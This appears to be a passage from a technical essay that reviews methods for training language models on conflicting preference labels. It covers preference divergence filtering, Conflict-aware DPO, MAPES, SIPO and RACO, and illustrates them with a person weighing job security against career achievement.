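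The woman's case might work similarly. Suppose she always gives security a weight of 0.6 and achievement 0.4, but having a year's savings reduces the importance of a steady salary to 30% of what it would otherwise be. Security then contributes 0.18 against 0.4 for achievement, and she prefers "go". When the savings run out, she prefers "stay" again. A method that took her savings as an input could predict both choices from one set of weights and apply what it learned to a different job offer.

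Her family and career contexts may not fit this pattern, because nothing about the offer changes between them. If they don't, she would need separate weights for each. Splitting 15 comparisons between the two contexts would raise the standard error in the earlier example from 0.14 to about 0.20, and someone would have to record which context each choice came from. A person's weights may also shift over time. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes static preferences. They note that existing datasets mostly capture people's preferences at a single point in time, and so offer little data on how weights shift.

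## When should conflicting comparisons count for less, or be dropped?

Bayesian Pairwise Merging learns most from comparisons in which each answer is better on a different value. Other methods give these comparisons less weight or delete them, because training on them with ordinary DPO can harm a model. The woman may have chosen "go" over "stay" by mistake, in which case the comparison is best deleted. But she may have carefully decided to accept less security, which would make it one of the most useful comparisons in her data. A filter that uses only the responses' scores treats both cases the same way.

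### How the other criteria enter the DPO loss

Zhang and colleagues, who found conflicts in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback, start with data in which each comparison has a label for only one of $\kappa$ criteria. They want a model that does well on the average of all the criteria, so they maximise the average reward minus the usual KL penalty. The best model is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\kappa\beta}\sum_k r_k(x, y)\Big) \Big/ Z(x).$$

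Taking logarithms and solving for the reward of one criterion, $j$, gives

$$r_j(x, y) = \kappa\beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \kappa\beta\log Z(x) - \sum_{k \ne j} r_k(x, y).$$

In the Bradley–Terry model $Z(x)$ cancels, as it does in ordinary DPO, but the other rewards remain. If $m$ is the margin between the two implicit rewards, the loss for a comparison labelled under criterion $j$ is

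$$-\log \sigma(\kappa m + \Delta\phi_j), \qquad \Delta\phi_j = -\sum_{k \neq j}\big[r_k(x, y_w) - r_k(x, y_l)\big].$$

The offset $\Delta\phi_j$ is the preference divergence. It is positive when the other criteria together favour the rejected response. A positive offset makes the update smaller.

Suppose "stay" is 3 points better on security and "go" is 2 points better on achievement. If the woman marks "stay" as better for security, the offset is +2. At the start of training, the update's scaling factor is 0.12, compared with 0.5 without an offset. If she marks "go" as better for achievement, the offset is +3 and the factor is 0.05. If "stay" were also 2 points better on achievement, the offset for the security comparison would be −2 and the factor 0.88.

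With enough data, both kinds of label lead to the same margin for "stay". Her security labels favour "stay" with log-odds of 3, so $2m + 2 = 3$ and the margin $m$ is 0.5. Her achievement labels also give a margin of 0.5. This is the average of the log-odds from the two sets of labels, 3 and −2, so the full loss turns her conflicting labels into a compromise that weighs both values equally.

### Choosing data by preference divergence

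Zhang and colleagues recommend a simpler method that gives up this property. Errors in the estimated rewards would feed directly into the loss, so they use the offset only to select comparisons and then run ordinary DPO on the selection. The selection takes four steps:

1. Train a small reward model for each criterion on some of the comparisons labelled under it. In the main experiments this was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on 30% of the data.
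2. Use each reward model to predict the gap between the two responses in comparisons labelled under the other criteria.
3. Put the gaps on a common scale and cap them at −1 and 1.
4. For each comparison, add up the other criteria's gaps and reverse the sign. Keep the comparisons with the most negative totals.

With four criteria, the total runs from −3 to 3. A comparison labelled for honesty, with gaps of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 on the other three criteria, scores −1.8 and is a good candidate to keep. One with gaps of −0.5, 0.2 and −0.6 scores +0.9 and would probably be dropped. Reward models tend to favour long responses, so the researchers also penalise length when training them. Without the penalty, the final win rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 13.8% to 11.7%.

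The comparisons with the most negative offsets start with the highest loss under the full objective, so training has the most room to reduce their loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that selecting these comparisons minimises both an upper and a lower bound on the full loss. The proof assumes that the trained model's margins stay within the same limits whichever comparisons it trains on. Even under that assumption, minimising the bounds doesn't guarantee the lowest loss.

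### Results with 30% of the data

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on their versions of UltraFeedback with different shares of conflicting labels. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's length-adjusted win rate (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training data | 10% of labels in conflict | 30% of labels in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| All comparisons | 21.1 | 16.4 |
| All, relabelled by average rating | 22.2 | 22.2 |
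| All, with the offset in the loss | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| Random 30% | 19.6 | 18.8 |
| 30% chosen by one general reward model | 23.3 | 21.8 |
| 30% chosen by preference divergence | 26.1 | 24.7 |

Ordinary DPO on all the data lost almost five points as conflict rose, while training on the selected 30% lost less than two. Selection also cut computing time from 33.6 to 18.6 GPU-hours, including training the reward models. The method also helped on Qwen2.5-7B (22.2 against 15.6 with all the data) and on HelpSteer with half the comparisons (12.1 against 10.0 for Llama).

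Removing conflict explains only part of this gain. In the first column, 90% of the labels agree with the overall preference, so keeping only 30% of the comparisons also discards agreeing ones that make up at least 60% of the dataset. Relabelling by average rating removes the contradictory labels without deleting any comparisons, but it gained only one point over training on all the data, while selection gained five. A general reward model with no separate criteria gained two. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from picking comparisons with a clear winner. In the second column, relabelling gained almost six points and selection about eight, so contradictory labels matter more when there are many of them.

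The researchers also reversed the selection and trained on the 30% of comparisons with the most positive offsets. In the high-conflict dataset, this model did worse than the starting model, and they conclude that such data should be discarded. But in these comparisons the chosen response is usually worse on most of the criteria, and the judge rated general qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, so training on them teaches a model to write worse answers by that standard. This is a good reason to remove them from a general dataset, but it gives little reason to remove them when training a model for someone who cares most about the one criterion that favoured the chosen response.

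### The argument over removal

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, make a different case for removal. They train one model per value and then average the models' weights. They argue that conflict pairs pull the shared weights in opposite directions, so that models trained on them don't combine well. Their filter scores each pair by how evenly the $n$ values favour the chosen response:

$$\text{VC} = \frac{\sum_k g_k}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}},$$

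where $g_k$ is the rescaled gap on value $k$. The score is 1 if every gap is positive and of the same size. With two values, a threshold of 0.71 keeps only pairs in which both favour the chosen response, and a threshold of 0 keeps any pair with a positive total. Xu and colleagues report better trade-offs than existing methods, though they accept that some human values inherently conflict.

Two criteria can conflict even when every label is correct. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a question about what Real Madrid's president thinks of Ronaldo's contract. The part of the model trained for helpfulness speculates about the player's future, which makes the answer seem more useful, while the part trained for honesty gives only what the source passage supports. Deleting this comparison would not make the two criteria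 agree on similar questions.

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, argue that pairs on which criteria conflict can be especially informative. Their method chooses which labels to collect when annotation is expensive, and it chooses separately for each criterion on a pair. It favours labels that are likely to differ from the model's current preference and to move its weights in a new direction. If the model gives "stay" a 60% chance of being preferred, while the predicted chance is 90% for security and 20% for achievement, both labels are worth collecting because both would correct the model.

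In one paper's analysis, leaving out all conflicting pairs discarded useful information and made the models worse. According to the same paper, filtering also becomes less practical as the number of criteria grows, because fewer pairs have unanimous support. With the same budget of 1,800 labels, the paper's full method raised Qwen3.5-9B's average reward on PKU-SafeRLHF to 10.72, compared with 9.37 for randomly chosen labels. The gains were much smaller on UltraFeedback (80.01 against 79.69) and HelpSteer (69.55 against 69.46).

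These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. In the preference divergence experiments, ordinary DPO received labels without their criteria, so opposite labels looked like contradictions. Vu and colleagues compute a separate loss for each criterion, then combine the losses using a method from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. The method looks for an update that avoids improving one criterion at the expense of another. Chen and colleagues prove that it reaches a point where no small change would improve every criterion at once, and that it respects weights chosen by the user. Conflicting labels may therefore do much less harm when training keeps track of their criteria, although someone still has to supply the weights.

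### A balance computed before training

In *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, Liu and Yan (2026) propose Conflict-aware DPO, a middle course between keeping conflicting comparisons and deleting them. Each pair in their data has one overall preference, and a separate criterion, such as length or correctness, gives every response a cost $c$. In a conflict pair, the preferred response has the higher cost, so learning the preference tends to raise the model's average cost. In a matching pair, the preferred response has an equal or lower cost, so learning the preference tends to lower the average.

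Early in training, a pair's effect on the average cost is roughly the product of three things: the strength of the DPO update, the cost gap $\Delta c = c(x, y_w) - c(x, y_l)$, and a factor for how strongly learning this pair affects costs in general. The update strength is the same for every pair at the start. Liu and Yan assume that the third factor is also about the same for both kinds of pair, so only the cost gaps remain. If $p$ is the share of conflict pairs, the ratio of downward to upward pressure is

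$$\rho = \frac{(1-p)\;\overline{|\Delta c|}_{\text{match}}}{p\;\overline{\Delta c}_{\text{conflict}}}.$$

Suppose 60% of the pairs conflict, with an average gap of 2, and 40% match, with an average gap of 1. The upward pressure is $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ and the downward pressure is $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$, so the ratio of downward to upward pressure is 1/3. If the conflict pairs all have the same gap, giving them an average weight of 1/3 cuts the upward pressure to 0.4, which matches the downward pressure. If the conflict pairs had an average gap of only 0.5, the ratio would be 1.33, and Liu and Yan would leave the data unchanged even though most of the pairs conflict.

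### Weights and a shifted margin

When the ratio is below 1, matching pairs keep a weight of 1 and conflict pairs get

$$w = \exp\big(-(|\Delta s|/\tau)^p\big).$$

Here $\Delta s$ is the gap in the criterion's score, and $p$ now sets how sharply the weight falls. A program searches for the $\tau$ that makes the average weight of the conflict pairs equal to $\rho$. Liu and Yan set $p$ to 8, which makes the fall so steep that, in practice, the method keeps mild conflicts and deletes severe ones. A conflict half the size of $\tau$ keeps 99.6% of its weight, one equal to $\tau$ keeps 37%, and one 25% larger than $\tau$ keeps 0.3%.

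The balance also changes as the model learns. On HelpSteer2, Liu and Yan found that the ratio fell from 0.71 to 0.60 during ordinary DPO. They therefore add a second correction, which shifts the margin in the loss:

$$-\,w \log \sigma(m + \beta\lambda\,\Delta c).$$

The shift weakens the update for conflict pairs and strengthens it for matching pairs. The program starts with a small $\lambda$ and checks the average cost on the training pairs every 500 steps. If the cost has risen, it increases $\lambda$, up to a limit of

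$$\lambda_{\max} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta c]}{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta c^2]}\right).$$

If every gap in the example equals its group's average, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta c]$ is 0.8 and $\mathbb{E}[\Delta c^2]$ is 2.8, so $\beta\lambda$ can be at most 0.57. At that limit, the factor that scales the first update would be 0.24 for a conflict pair and 0.64 for a matching pair.

This shift has the same form as the preference divergence offset, with the cost as a negative reward. It trains the model towards the preference minus $\beta\lambda$ times the cost, so $\lambda$ acts as a trade-off weight. But the balance of the dataset determines $\lambda$, and nobody has asked the user how much the cost matters.

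### Results on six domains

Liu and Yan first trained models with different average weights on the conflict pairs to find the weight at which the cost stopped rising. The last column compares that weight with the ratio computed in advance.

| Dataset | Preference | Separate criterion | Conflict pairs | Ratio | Measured balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | helpfulness | length | 57% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
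| GSM8K (school mathematics) | detailed explanation | correctness | 71% | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| ARC (school science) | reward model's score | correctness | 58% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Math-Calc | amount of calculation | correctness | 56% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| TL;DR (summaries) | human preference | length | 58% | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpfulness | safety | 2.5% | at least 1 | none |

The ratio led to the right decision on all six datasets, but so would counting the conflicting pairs, because more than half the pairs conflict in the five datasets that needed correction and hardly any do in the sixth. The experiment therefore doesn't show that measuring the gaps improves the decision. A better test would use a dataset in which most conflicts are small, like the second version of the example. The ratio is a moderately good guide to how much weight to use, though in four of the five cases it was too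 high to stop the cost from rising.

Deleting every conflict pair lowered the cost in all six domains. But on HelpSteer2, GSM8K, ARC and Math-Calc, the model's tendency to favour the preferred responses increased only 7% to 41% as much as it did with ordinary DPO. On TL;DR, it fell below its level before training. Liu and Yan measured this on the training pairs, including those the filter had removed, so some shortfall was inevitable.

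The evidence for the full method is harder to interpret because the paper gives two different figures for how much ordinary DPO raises the cost.

| Dataset | DPO, first experiment | DPO, main comparison | Conflict-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (characters) | +20 | +59 | +18.7 |
| GSM8K (chance of error) | +0.059 | +0.129 | +0.082 |
| ARC (chance of error) | +0.019 | +0.055 | +0.046 |
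| Math-Calc (chance of error) | +0.026 | +0.071 | +0.066 |

Conflict-aware DPO reduces the rise by 68% on HelpSteer2 but by only 7% on Math-Calc, measured against ordinary DPO's results in the main comparison. Measured against ordinary DPO's results in the first experiment, it hardly helps on HelpSteer2 and does worse than ordinary DPO on the other three datasets. Ordinary DPO gives the preferred response the same probability in both experiments, which is surprising if the two models differ as much as the difference in the rise suggests. The main comparison may combine figures from two training runs. If so, the reported gain in preference learning, from 0.566 to 0.640 on HelpSteer2, may not be a fair comparison either.

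A separate breakdown shows that the weights account for most of the reduction in the rise in length. On HelpSteer2, the weights alone cut the rise from 59 characters to 20, and adding the margin shift cut it only slightly further, to 18.7. The weights also reduced the rise for three other base models. An LLM judge rated 75.5% of comparisons between Conflict-aware DPO and ordinary DPO as ties, preferring Conflict-aware DPO in 14.1% and ordinary DPO in 10.5%, so any loss of response quality was probably small.

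### A separate expert for each value

Conflicting comparisons can also stay in the data if they train different weights. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score on each of UltraFeedback's four values, and assign the comparison to the value with the largest positive difference. They then train one expert for each value. If "stay" scores 3 points higher than "go" on security and 2 points lower on achievement, the comparison trains the security expert when the woman chooses "stay" and the achievement expert when she chooses "go".

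Each comparison has a weight of

$$\frac{g}{\bar g}\,\big(1 + \max(e, 0)\big),$$

where $g$ is the gap on the assigned value, $\bar g$ is the average of such gaps, and $e$ is $g$ minus the average gap on the other values. If all four gaps are 2, the second factor is 1. If the assigned value has a gap of 2 and the others have gaps of −1, −1 and 0, the factor is 3.67. A comparison that the other values oppose therefore counts more, whereas selection by preference divergence would probably delete it.

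It is unclear how many conflicting comparisons the experiments contained, because descriptions of the filtering differ. According to one, the filter removes pairs in which the chosen response has a lower value score than the rejected one. If that rule applies to each value separately, no conflicting pairs would remain. According to another, the filter removes only pairs whose overall preference favours the rejected response.

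The last two stages merge the experts and train the merged model for one more pass through the data. The merging rule keeps the largest fifth of each expert's changes and favours those that help the expert's own value. Where changes differ in direction, it adds them up to decide which direction to use. The table shows average scores over five benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
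| Before training | 41.2 | 34.2 |
| DPO | 42.3 | 42.9 |
| Plain average of the experts | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| MAPES | 49.0 | 46.2 |

MAPES had the highest average score on all four models tested, though instruction-following got slightly worse on some of them. On Qwen2.5-7B, assigning comparisons to experts at random lowered the average to 45.3, and training a single expert on the same data lowered it to 46.0. Sorting the comparisons and training separate experts both seem to help. But without the final training stage, the merged model scored only 35.7, below the untrained model. The merging rule probably caused this low score. Conflict between the values is unlikely to be the main cause, since a plain average of the same experts did well without further training.

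Kim and Lee also measured the direction in which each of the four values would change the base model's weights. The average cosine similarity between directions was 0.51, and every pair had a positive similarity, so one update could improve all four values. About 71% of the individual weights would increase for some values and decrease for others, compared with 87.5% for four unrelated directions. On this dataset, then, the values conflict less than one would expect from the argument for filtering.

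### Fit to one person's values

None of these experiments used one person's conflicting choices, and each method relies on an assumption that may not hold for such data. Preference divergence assumes that the criteria are compatible and equally important. Zhang and colleagues define a conflict as a disagreement with a true overall preference and attribute it mainly to poor data, so a comparison that favours one value at the expense of the others looks like a mistake. They suggest unequal weights as future work, but someone would have to know the woman's weights before filtering the choices that reveal them.

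A filter can even reverse the preference shown in her data. Suppose the rescaled gaps between "stay" and "go" are 3 on security and −2 on achievement, and she chooses "go" in 80 of 100 comparisons because achievement matters more to her. Xu and colleagues' score is about 0.20 when she chooses "stay" and −0.20 when she chooses "go". With a threshold of 0, the filter keeps her 20 choices of "stay" and deletes the other 80. DPO then trains the model to prefer "stay", because every remaining comparison favors it. A threshold of 0.71 would delete all 100, which would at least leave the model's starting preference unchanged.

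Conflict-aware DPO has a similar problem, because one criterion acts as a constraint. If a developer treats financial risk as the cost, every choice of "go" is a conflict pair. Suppose the person chooses "go" 90 times out of 100 and the cost gap is always the same size. Each "go" choice gets a weight of 10/90, or 1/9, so the 90 choices count as 10. The data are now evenly split, and the margin shift tilts them slightly towards "stay". Any majority for "go" would end the same way. If she had chosen "stay" 90 times, the method would leave her data unchanged and DPO would amplify her preference as usual. Treating missed opportunities as the cost would reverse these results.

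That asymmetry makes sense for arithmetic errors or dangerous advice, which a user's taste for detailed explanations shouldn't excuse. It could also suit a limit the woman sets for herself, such as never risking her rent. But Conflict-aware DPO controls the average cost, so cautious answers to some questions can offset a risky answer to another. A firm limit would need a separate check on each response.

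MAPES keeps both sides of a person's value conflict but loses their proportions, because Kim and Lee cut every value's data to the size of the smallest set. If 90 of her choices went to the achievement expert and 10 to the security expert, this would delete 80 of the 90. The merged model would then not reflect how often she put achievement first.

A developer could avoid these problems by training an expert for each value on clear comparisons, including other people's, and using her own hard choices to set the weights for mixing the experts. In the earlier example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, deleting ten hard choices would lose as much information about her weights as deleting about 260 comparisons in which both values favoured the same answer to different degrees. The filter for the experts' data would have to be fairly loose, because if every comparison in the security expert's data also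 favoured achievement, the two experts would learn much the same thing and changing their weights would have little effect on the advice.

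## Can training find responses that serve both values?

Deleting a conflicting comparison removes a contradiction from the data, but it doesn't teach the model a better answer than "stay" or "go". The woman might prefer a third answer, such as keeping her job while she tests the start-up part-time. Two methods try to make responses serve both values better at once. SIPO, from Li and colleagues, has the model write new responses and adds them to the training data. Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives (RACO), from Chen and colleagues, leaves the data unchanged and changes the direction in which training moves the model's weights.

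### Pareto improvements

Suppose response $a$ is better on one value and response $b$ is better on another. A third response $c$ is a Pareto improvement if it beats both of them on every value $k$:

$$r_k(x, c) > \max\{r_k(x, a),\; r_k(x, b)\}.$$

Here are invented scores out of 10 for four answers to the woman.

| Answer | Security | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 8 | 3 |
| Go | 3 | 8 |
| Weekend trial: help the start-up unpaid, then decide | 7 | 6 |
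| Paid trial: build its first product part-time, while it keeps the team-leader job open for six months | 9 | 9 |

The paid trial is a Pareto improvement. She would keep her salary and add to her savings, and she would take over the team after finishing a product. The weekend trial is a compromise, because "stay" is still safer and "go" still does more for her career. Whether she prefers it depends on how she weights security and career. With equal weights she would prefer it to both original answers, but with a weight of 0.9 on security she would rather stay. She would prefer the paid trial to both whatever her weights are, so nobody has to work them out before recommending it.

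No Pareto improvement exists if one of the original responses is already as good as possible on its value. For example, a plain refusal is about as harmless as a response can be. Circumstances can also rule out a Pareto improvement in her options, such as when the start-up wants her full-time by Friday. A response could still improve on both texts by explaining both risks more clearly, but it wouldn't give her a better option.

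### How SIPO creates new responses

Li and colleagues work with two criteria at a time. Their method has five steps:

1. Train one model for each criterion, using DPO on the original comparisons.
2. For each prompt with a conflicting comparison, generate new responses from a blend of the two models. The blend combines their scores for each possible next token, and the program tries several different weights.
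3. Have one of the models suggest improvements to each new response, and have the blend rewrite the response accordingly.
4. Use the trained models as reward models, and select a response that beats both originals on both criteria.
5. Train each model further on two new comparisons, with the selected response preferred to each of the originals.

In the woman's case, the security model would start by learning to prefer "stay" to "go", and the achievement model would learn the reverse. In the last step, both would learn to prefer the paid trial to either, so their new labels would no longer conflict.

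### Results from 2025

Li and colleagues tested SIPO mainly on Llama-2-7B. They used helpfulness and harmlessness from BeaverTails, and correctness and verbosity from HelpSteer, counting longer answers as better. They obtained 2,102 new responses from 2,500 conflicting comparisons in BeaverTails, and 369 from 582 in HelpSteer. If each comparison supplied at most one response, the method succeeded for 84% of the BeaverTails comparisons and 63% of the HelpSteer ones.

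The SIPO paper compares methods by varying the weights on the two criteria and plotting each method's Pareto front, the results that none of the method's other results beat on both criteria. SIPO's front was better than that of the original blend without the new comparisons and that of plain weighting, which adds the two DPO losses in fixed proportions. Both criteria improved on HelpSteer, while most of the gain on BeaverTails was in helpfulness.

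The filter mattered more than the rewriting. Without the filter, SIPO did worse than the original blend at some weights on HelpSteer. SIPO also gave no benefit when non-conflicting comparisons replaced the conflicting ones, so its gains seem to depend on conflict.

However, many of the new responses may not have been Pareto improvements. Separate reward models rated the HelpSteer responses higher than the originals on both criteria. For verbosity, the new responses averaged 2.3, compared with 1.8 for the better of the two originals. The new BeaverTails responses were much more harmless, but on average they scored 0.4 points lower on helpfulness than the responses originally preferred for helpfulness. The filter uses rewards from the models in training, so a response can pass it without being better by another measure.

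A response can also score well on both criteria without reconciling them. One BeaverTails question asks how the United States should prevent people on welfare from having children. SIPO's rewrite opens by defending people's right to make their own reproductive choices without government interference. It then repeats most of the original answer, including a proposal to pay people to delay having children. A similar response to the woman would warn her about her savings and then give the same advice to resign.

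### Gradient conflict

RACO starts from a separate DPO loss for each value. Training lowers a loss by moving the model's weights in the direction opposite to the loss's gradient. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, because a small step opposite to one gradient lowers that loss but raises the other.

Take a model with only two weights. Suppose the gradient of the security loss is $g_S = (4, 1)$ and that of the achievement loss is $g_A = (-1, 1)$. Their dot product is −3, so they conflict. If each value counts for half, the weighted sum is

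$$g_0 = \tfrac12 g_S + \tfrac12 g_A = (1.5,\; 1).$$

A small step of size $\eta$ against $g_0$ changes each loss by $-\eta$ times the dot product of $g_0$ with that loss's gradient. The security loss falls by $7\eta$, but the achievement loss rises by $0.5\eta$ despite its equal weight, because the security gradient is almost three times as long. A step against $(0, 1)$ would instead lower both losses by $\eta$.

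An older method, the multiple gradient descent algorithm, finds this better direction by taking the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Here the weights are 0.2 for security and 0.8 for achievement. The method computes them from the gradients alone, so they would be the same for a woman who cared mostly about security.

### RACO's correction

RACO begins with the weighted sum, using whatever weights the user has chosen, and adds a correction of limited length:

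$$G_0 = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{G_p}{\|G_p\|}, \qquad G_p = \sum_k p_k\, g_k.$$

The number $c$, between 0 and 1, limits how far the update can move from the weighted sum. The correction weights $p_k$ sum to one, and a program picks them to help whichever value would otherwise improve least. In the example, with $c = 0.4$, the whole correction goes to achievement.

| Update | Direction | Security loss | Achievement loss |
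|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (1.5, 1) | −7.0η | +0.5η |
| Multiple gradient descent | (0, 1) | −1.0η | −1.0η |
| RACO's correction | (0.99, 1.51) | −5.5η | −0.5η |

Chen and colleagues took this correction from an existing method, conflict-averse gradient descent. They found that the method could favour the less important value too much, so they added clipping, which caps each correction weight at the user's own weight for that value. The program then rescales the correction to its full length, so clipping changes only its direction. Clipping has no effect when the whole correction goes to one value, as in the table.

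They illustrate clipping with two prompts and two criteria that disagree completely about both. The user gives the criteria weights of 0.05 and 0.95.

| | Loss (weight 0.05) | Loss (weight 0.95) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Correction without clipping, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Correction with clipping, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
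| Weighted sum, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Correction without clipping, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Correction with clipping, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

After one step, only the unclipped correction has improved both criteria. Clipping improves the important criterion more, but it worsens the other one, and by more than the plain weighted sum does. After 100 steps, the weighted sum has the lowest weighted loss. Clipping therefore follows the user's weights only by losing some of the joint improvement that the correction was meant to provide.

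The unclipped step improved both criteria by moving towards the answer preferred under one criterion on the first prompt and the answer preferred under the other on the second. A model trained this way might become more cautious about the woman's job offer and bolder about her mortgage. The average loss for each value would fall, although neither answer would serve both values.

When the two values rank a single pair of responses in opposite ways, their gradients on that pair point in exactly opposite directions, so no training step can help both. The weighted loss then has the same form as the loss for contradictory choices, with the weight on security replacing the share of choices for "stay". So when $\beta$ is small, even a moderate weight on security can produce very one-sided advice.

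### RACO's guarantees

The guarantee mentioned earlier, that no small change would improve every criterion at once, follows from a stronger one. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step size, any point at which RACO settles is a critical point of the weighted loss, meaning that its gradient is zero. After $T$ steps, the smallest squared gradient so far is at most

$$\frac{2\,\mathcal{L}_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1 - c^2)\,T},$$

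where $\mathcal{L}_w(\theta_0)$ is the weighted loss at the start.

The theorem also covers $c = 0$, the plain weighted sum, where the bound is tightest. At $c = 0.4$, the bound is 19% larger. So the theorem shows that the correction does no lasting harm, but not that it leads to a better model than plain weighting. A second theorem shows that, with two criteria, the clipped correction guarantees at least as large a fall in the weighted loss at each step as the unclipped one, and often a larger fall. This theorem does not compare clipping with plain weighting.

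Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't cover training on random batches, which their experiments used, and don't show how many comparisons RACO needs. The case for RACO therefore depends on its test results.

### Summaries and safety

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 92,858 pairs of summaries. In each pair, the summary that people preferred was labelled better on quality, and the shorter one was labelled better on conciseness. The two labels favoured different summaries in 60% of the pairs. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, plain weighting generally improved quality but reduced conciseness, while RACO improved both. RACO also had the best Pareto front on both models.

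The measure behind this result applies $\sigma$ to the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected summaries in each held-out pair. When the criteria disagree on a pair, one criterion's score is $\sigma(z)$ and the other's is $\sigma(-z)$, which add to 1. Both averages can therefore rise together only because of pairs on which quality and conciseness agree. RACO may keep the conflicting pairs from interfering with what the model learns from the others, but this test can't show that it resolves the conflicts.

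A test of quality against faithfulness to the source is more informative because it scores newly written summaries of 2,000 Reddit posts. RACO again achieved better trade-offs between the two on both models, especially with unequal weights. The differences were small on Qwen3-4B, where faithfulness scores ranged from about 0.59 to 0.62. Both judges were small, older models.

The safety experiments trained instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 compared the responses, giving priority to harmlessness. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5.1 preferred RACO's response to the one from plain weighting.

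| Weight on helpfulness | Qwen3 Instruct | Qwen3 Base | Gemma 3 Instruct | Gemma 3 Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63.9 | 57.8 | 47.6 | 57.8 |
| 0.5 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 48.8 | 59.0 |
| 0.8 | 53.0 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 70.5 |

RACO won ten of the twelve comparisons, with an average of 57%. The percentages match whole numbers out of 166, which would give each a margin of error of about 8 points. Six of the wins exceed that margin and neither of the losses does, so RACO probably has a real but modest advantage. Some of that advantage may come from tuning, since Chen and colleagues varied $c$ from 0.4 to 0.8 across models, and plain weighting has no such setting.

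### Plain weighted mixing

Other work also finds that plain weighting is hard to beat by much. In *MGDA-Decoupled*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) compared equal weighting of four UltraFeedback criteria with a version of multiple gradient descent that gives more weight to whichever criteria seem further from their best value. They trained two small models and had GPT-4o compare their responses with the best ones in the dataset. The new method beat equal weighting on every criterion, but only by 0.3 to 1.4 points of net win rate (wins minus losses).

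Vári-Kakas and colleagues suggest that the gradients in this dataset rarely conflict, because criteria such as honesty and truthfulness often agree and all four sets of comparisons reuse the same responses. This fits Kim and Lee's finding that one update could improve all four values. The correction might matter more for values that conflict more strongly.

Weighted mixing can also support a compromise if the data contain one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, train on several responses to each prompt at once. Each criterion $k$ divides a total preference of 1 among the responses, and the training target is the weighted average of these shares:

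$$p^\lambda(y \mid x) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, p^{(k)}(y \mid x).$$

Suppose "stay", the weekend trial and "go" get 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under security, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 under achievement. With equal weights, the target is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the trial comes first although it is first under neither value. At $\beta = 0.1$, a model that fitted this target would multiply the trial's odds over either alternative by about 18. If the three responses had started out equally likely, the model would recommend the trial 90% of the time. The same amplification nearly erased one of her values in ordinary DPO, but here it favours the compromise. However, someone must first add the trial to the list of responses, a step that SIPO automates.

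The experiments by Sun and colleagues provide little evidence about conflicts between values, because they measured performance on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. On Llama-3.2-1B, weighting the criteria equally gave an average score of 46.2%, compared with 45.5% to 45.8% for any single criterion. Without WSC273, a test with only 273 questions, equal weighting has the lowest average of the five settings.

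They also propose sampling random weights during training so that users can adjust the trade-off later without retraining. But in the loss as they write it, the model never receives the weights as an input. Training on random weights is then equivalent to training on their average, so users still can't adjust the trade-off without retraining.

### From general criteria to one person's values

None of these experiments used a person's own conflicting values. Helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and conciseness are qualities of a text, and better writing can often improve several at once. But security and achievement depend on what happens to the woman after she follows the advice. A model could easily write a response that scores well on both by assuming that her employer allows outside work and that the start-up will wait, and SIPO's filter cannot check either assumption.

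Both methods also need more information than her comparisons contain. RACO needs a separate label for each value, as well as her trade-off weights. SIPO needs a model for each value. These models could learn from other people's comparisons, but the security model might then not match what she means by security, for example if she worries more about losing her health insurance than about her salary.

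RACO's weights might not change the advice she receives much if they applied only to general criteria. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a user has accidentally kicked a classmate and pretended nothing happened. Models trained with harmlessness weights of 0.8 and 0.5 both recommend apologising, listening and taking responsibility, and their responses differ mainly in tone. For the weights to change whether a model recommends the start-up, the losses would have to represent security and achievement themselves.

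SIPO's search for a third response is the part most likely to be useful to her, and it may not require fine-tuning. A model could propose several plans, score each one on security and achievement, and show her any that seem better than both "stay" and "go". She could then ask whether the start-up would accept part-time work, and she would learn more from the answer than from another round of training.

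## Which conflicts should training leave to the person?

If the start-up accepts part-time work, the woman may not have to choose between security and achievement. If it refuses, she must choose between "stay" and "go", and any method that decides for her has to assume how much each value counts. Some philosophers argue that certain choices have no correct weights. If so, a method that estimates weights from her choices would still produce numbers, but they wouldn't describe anything she believes.

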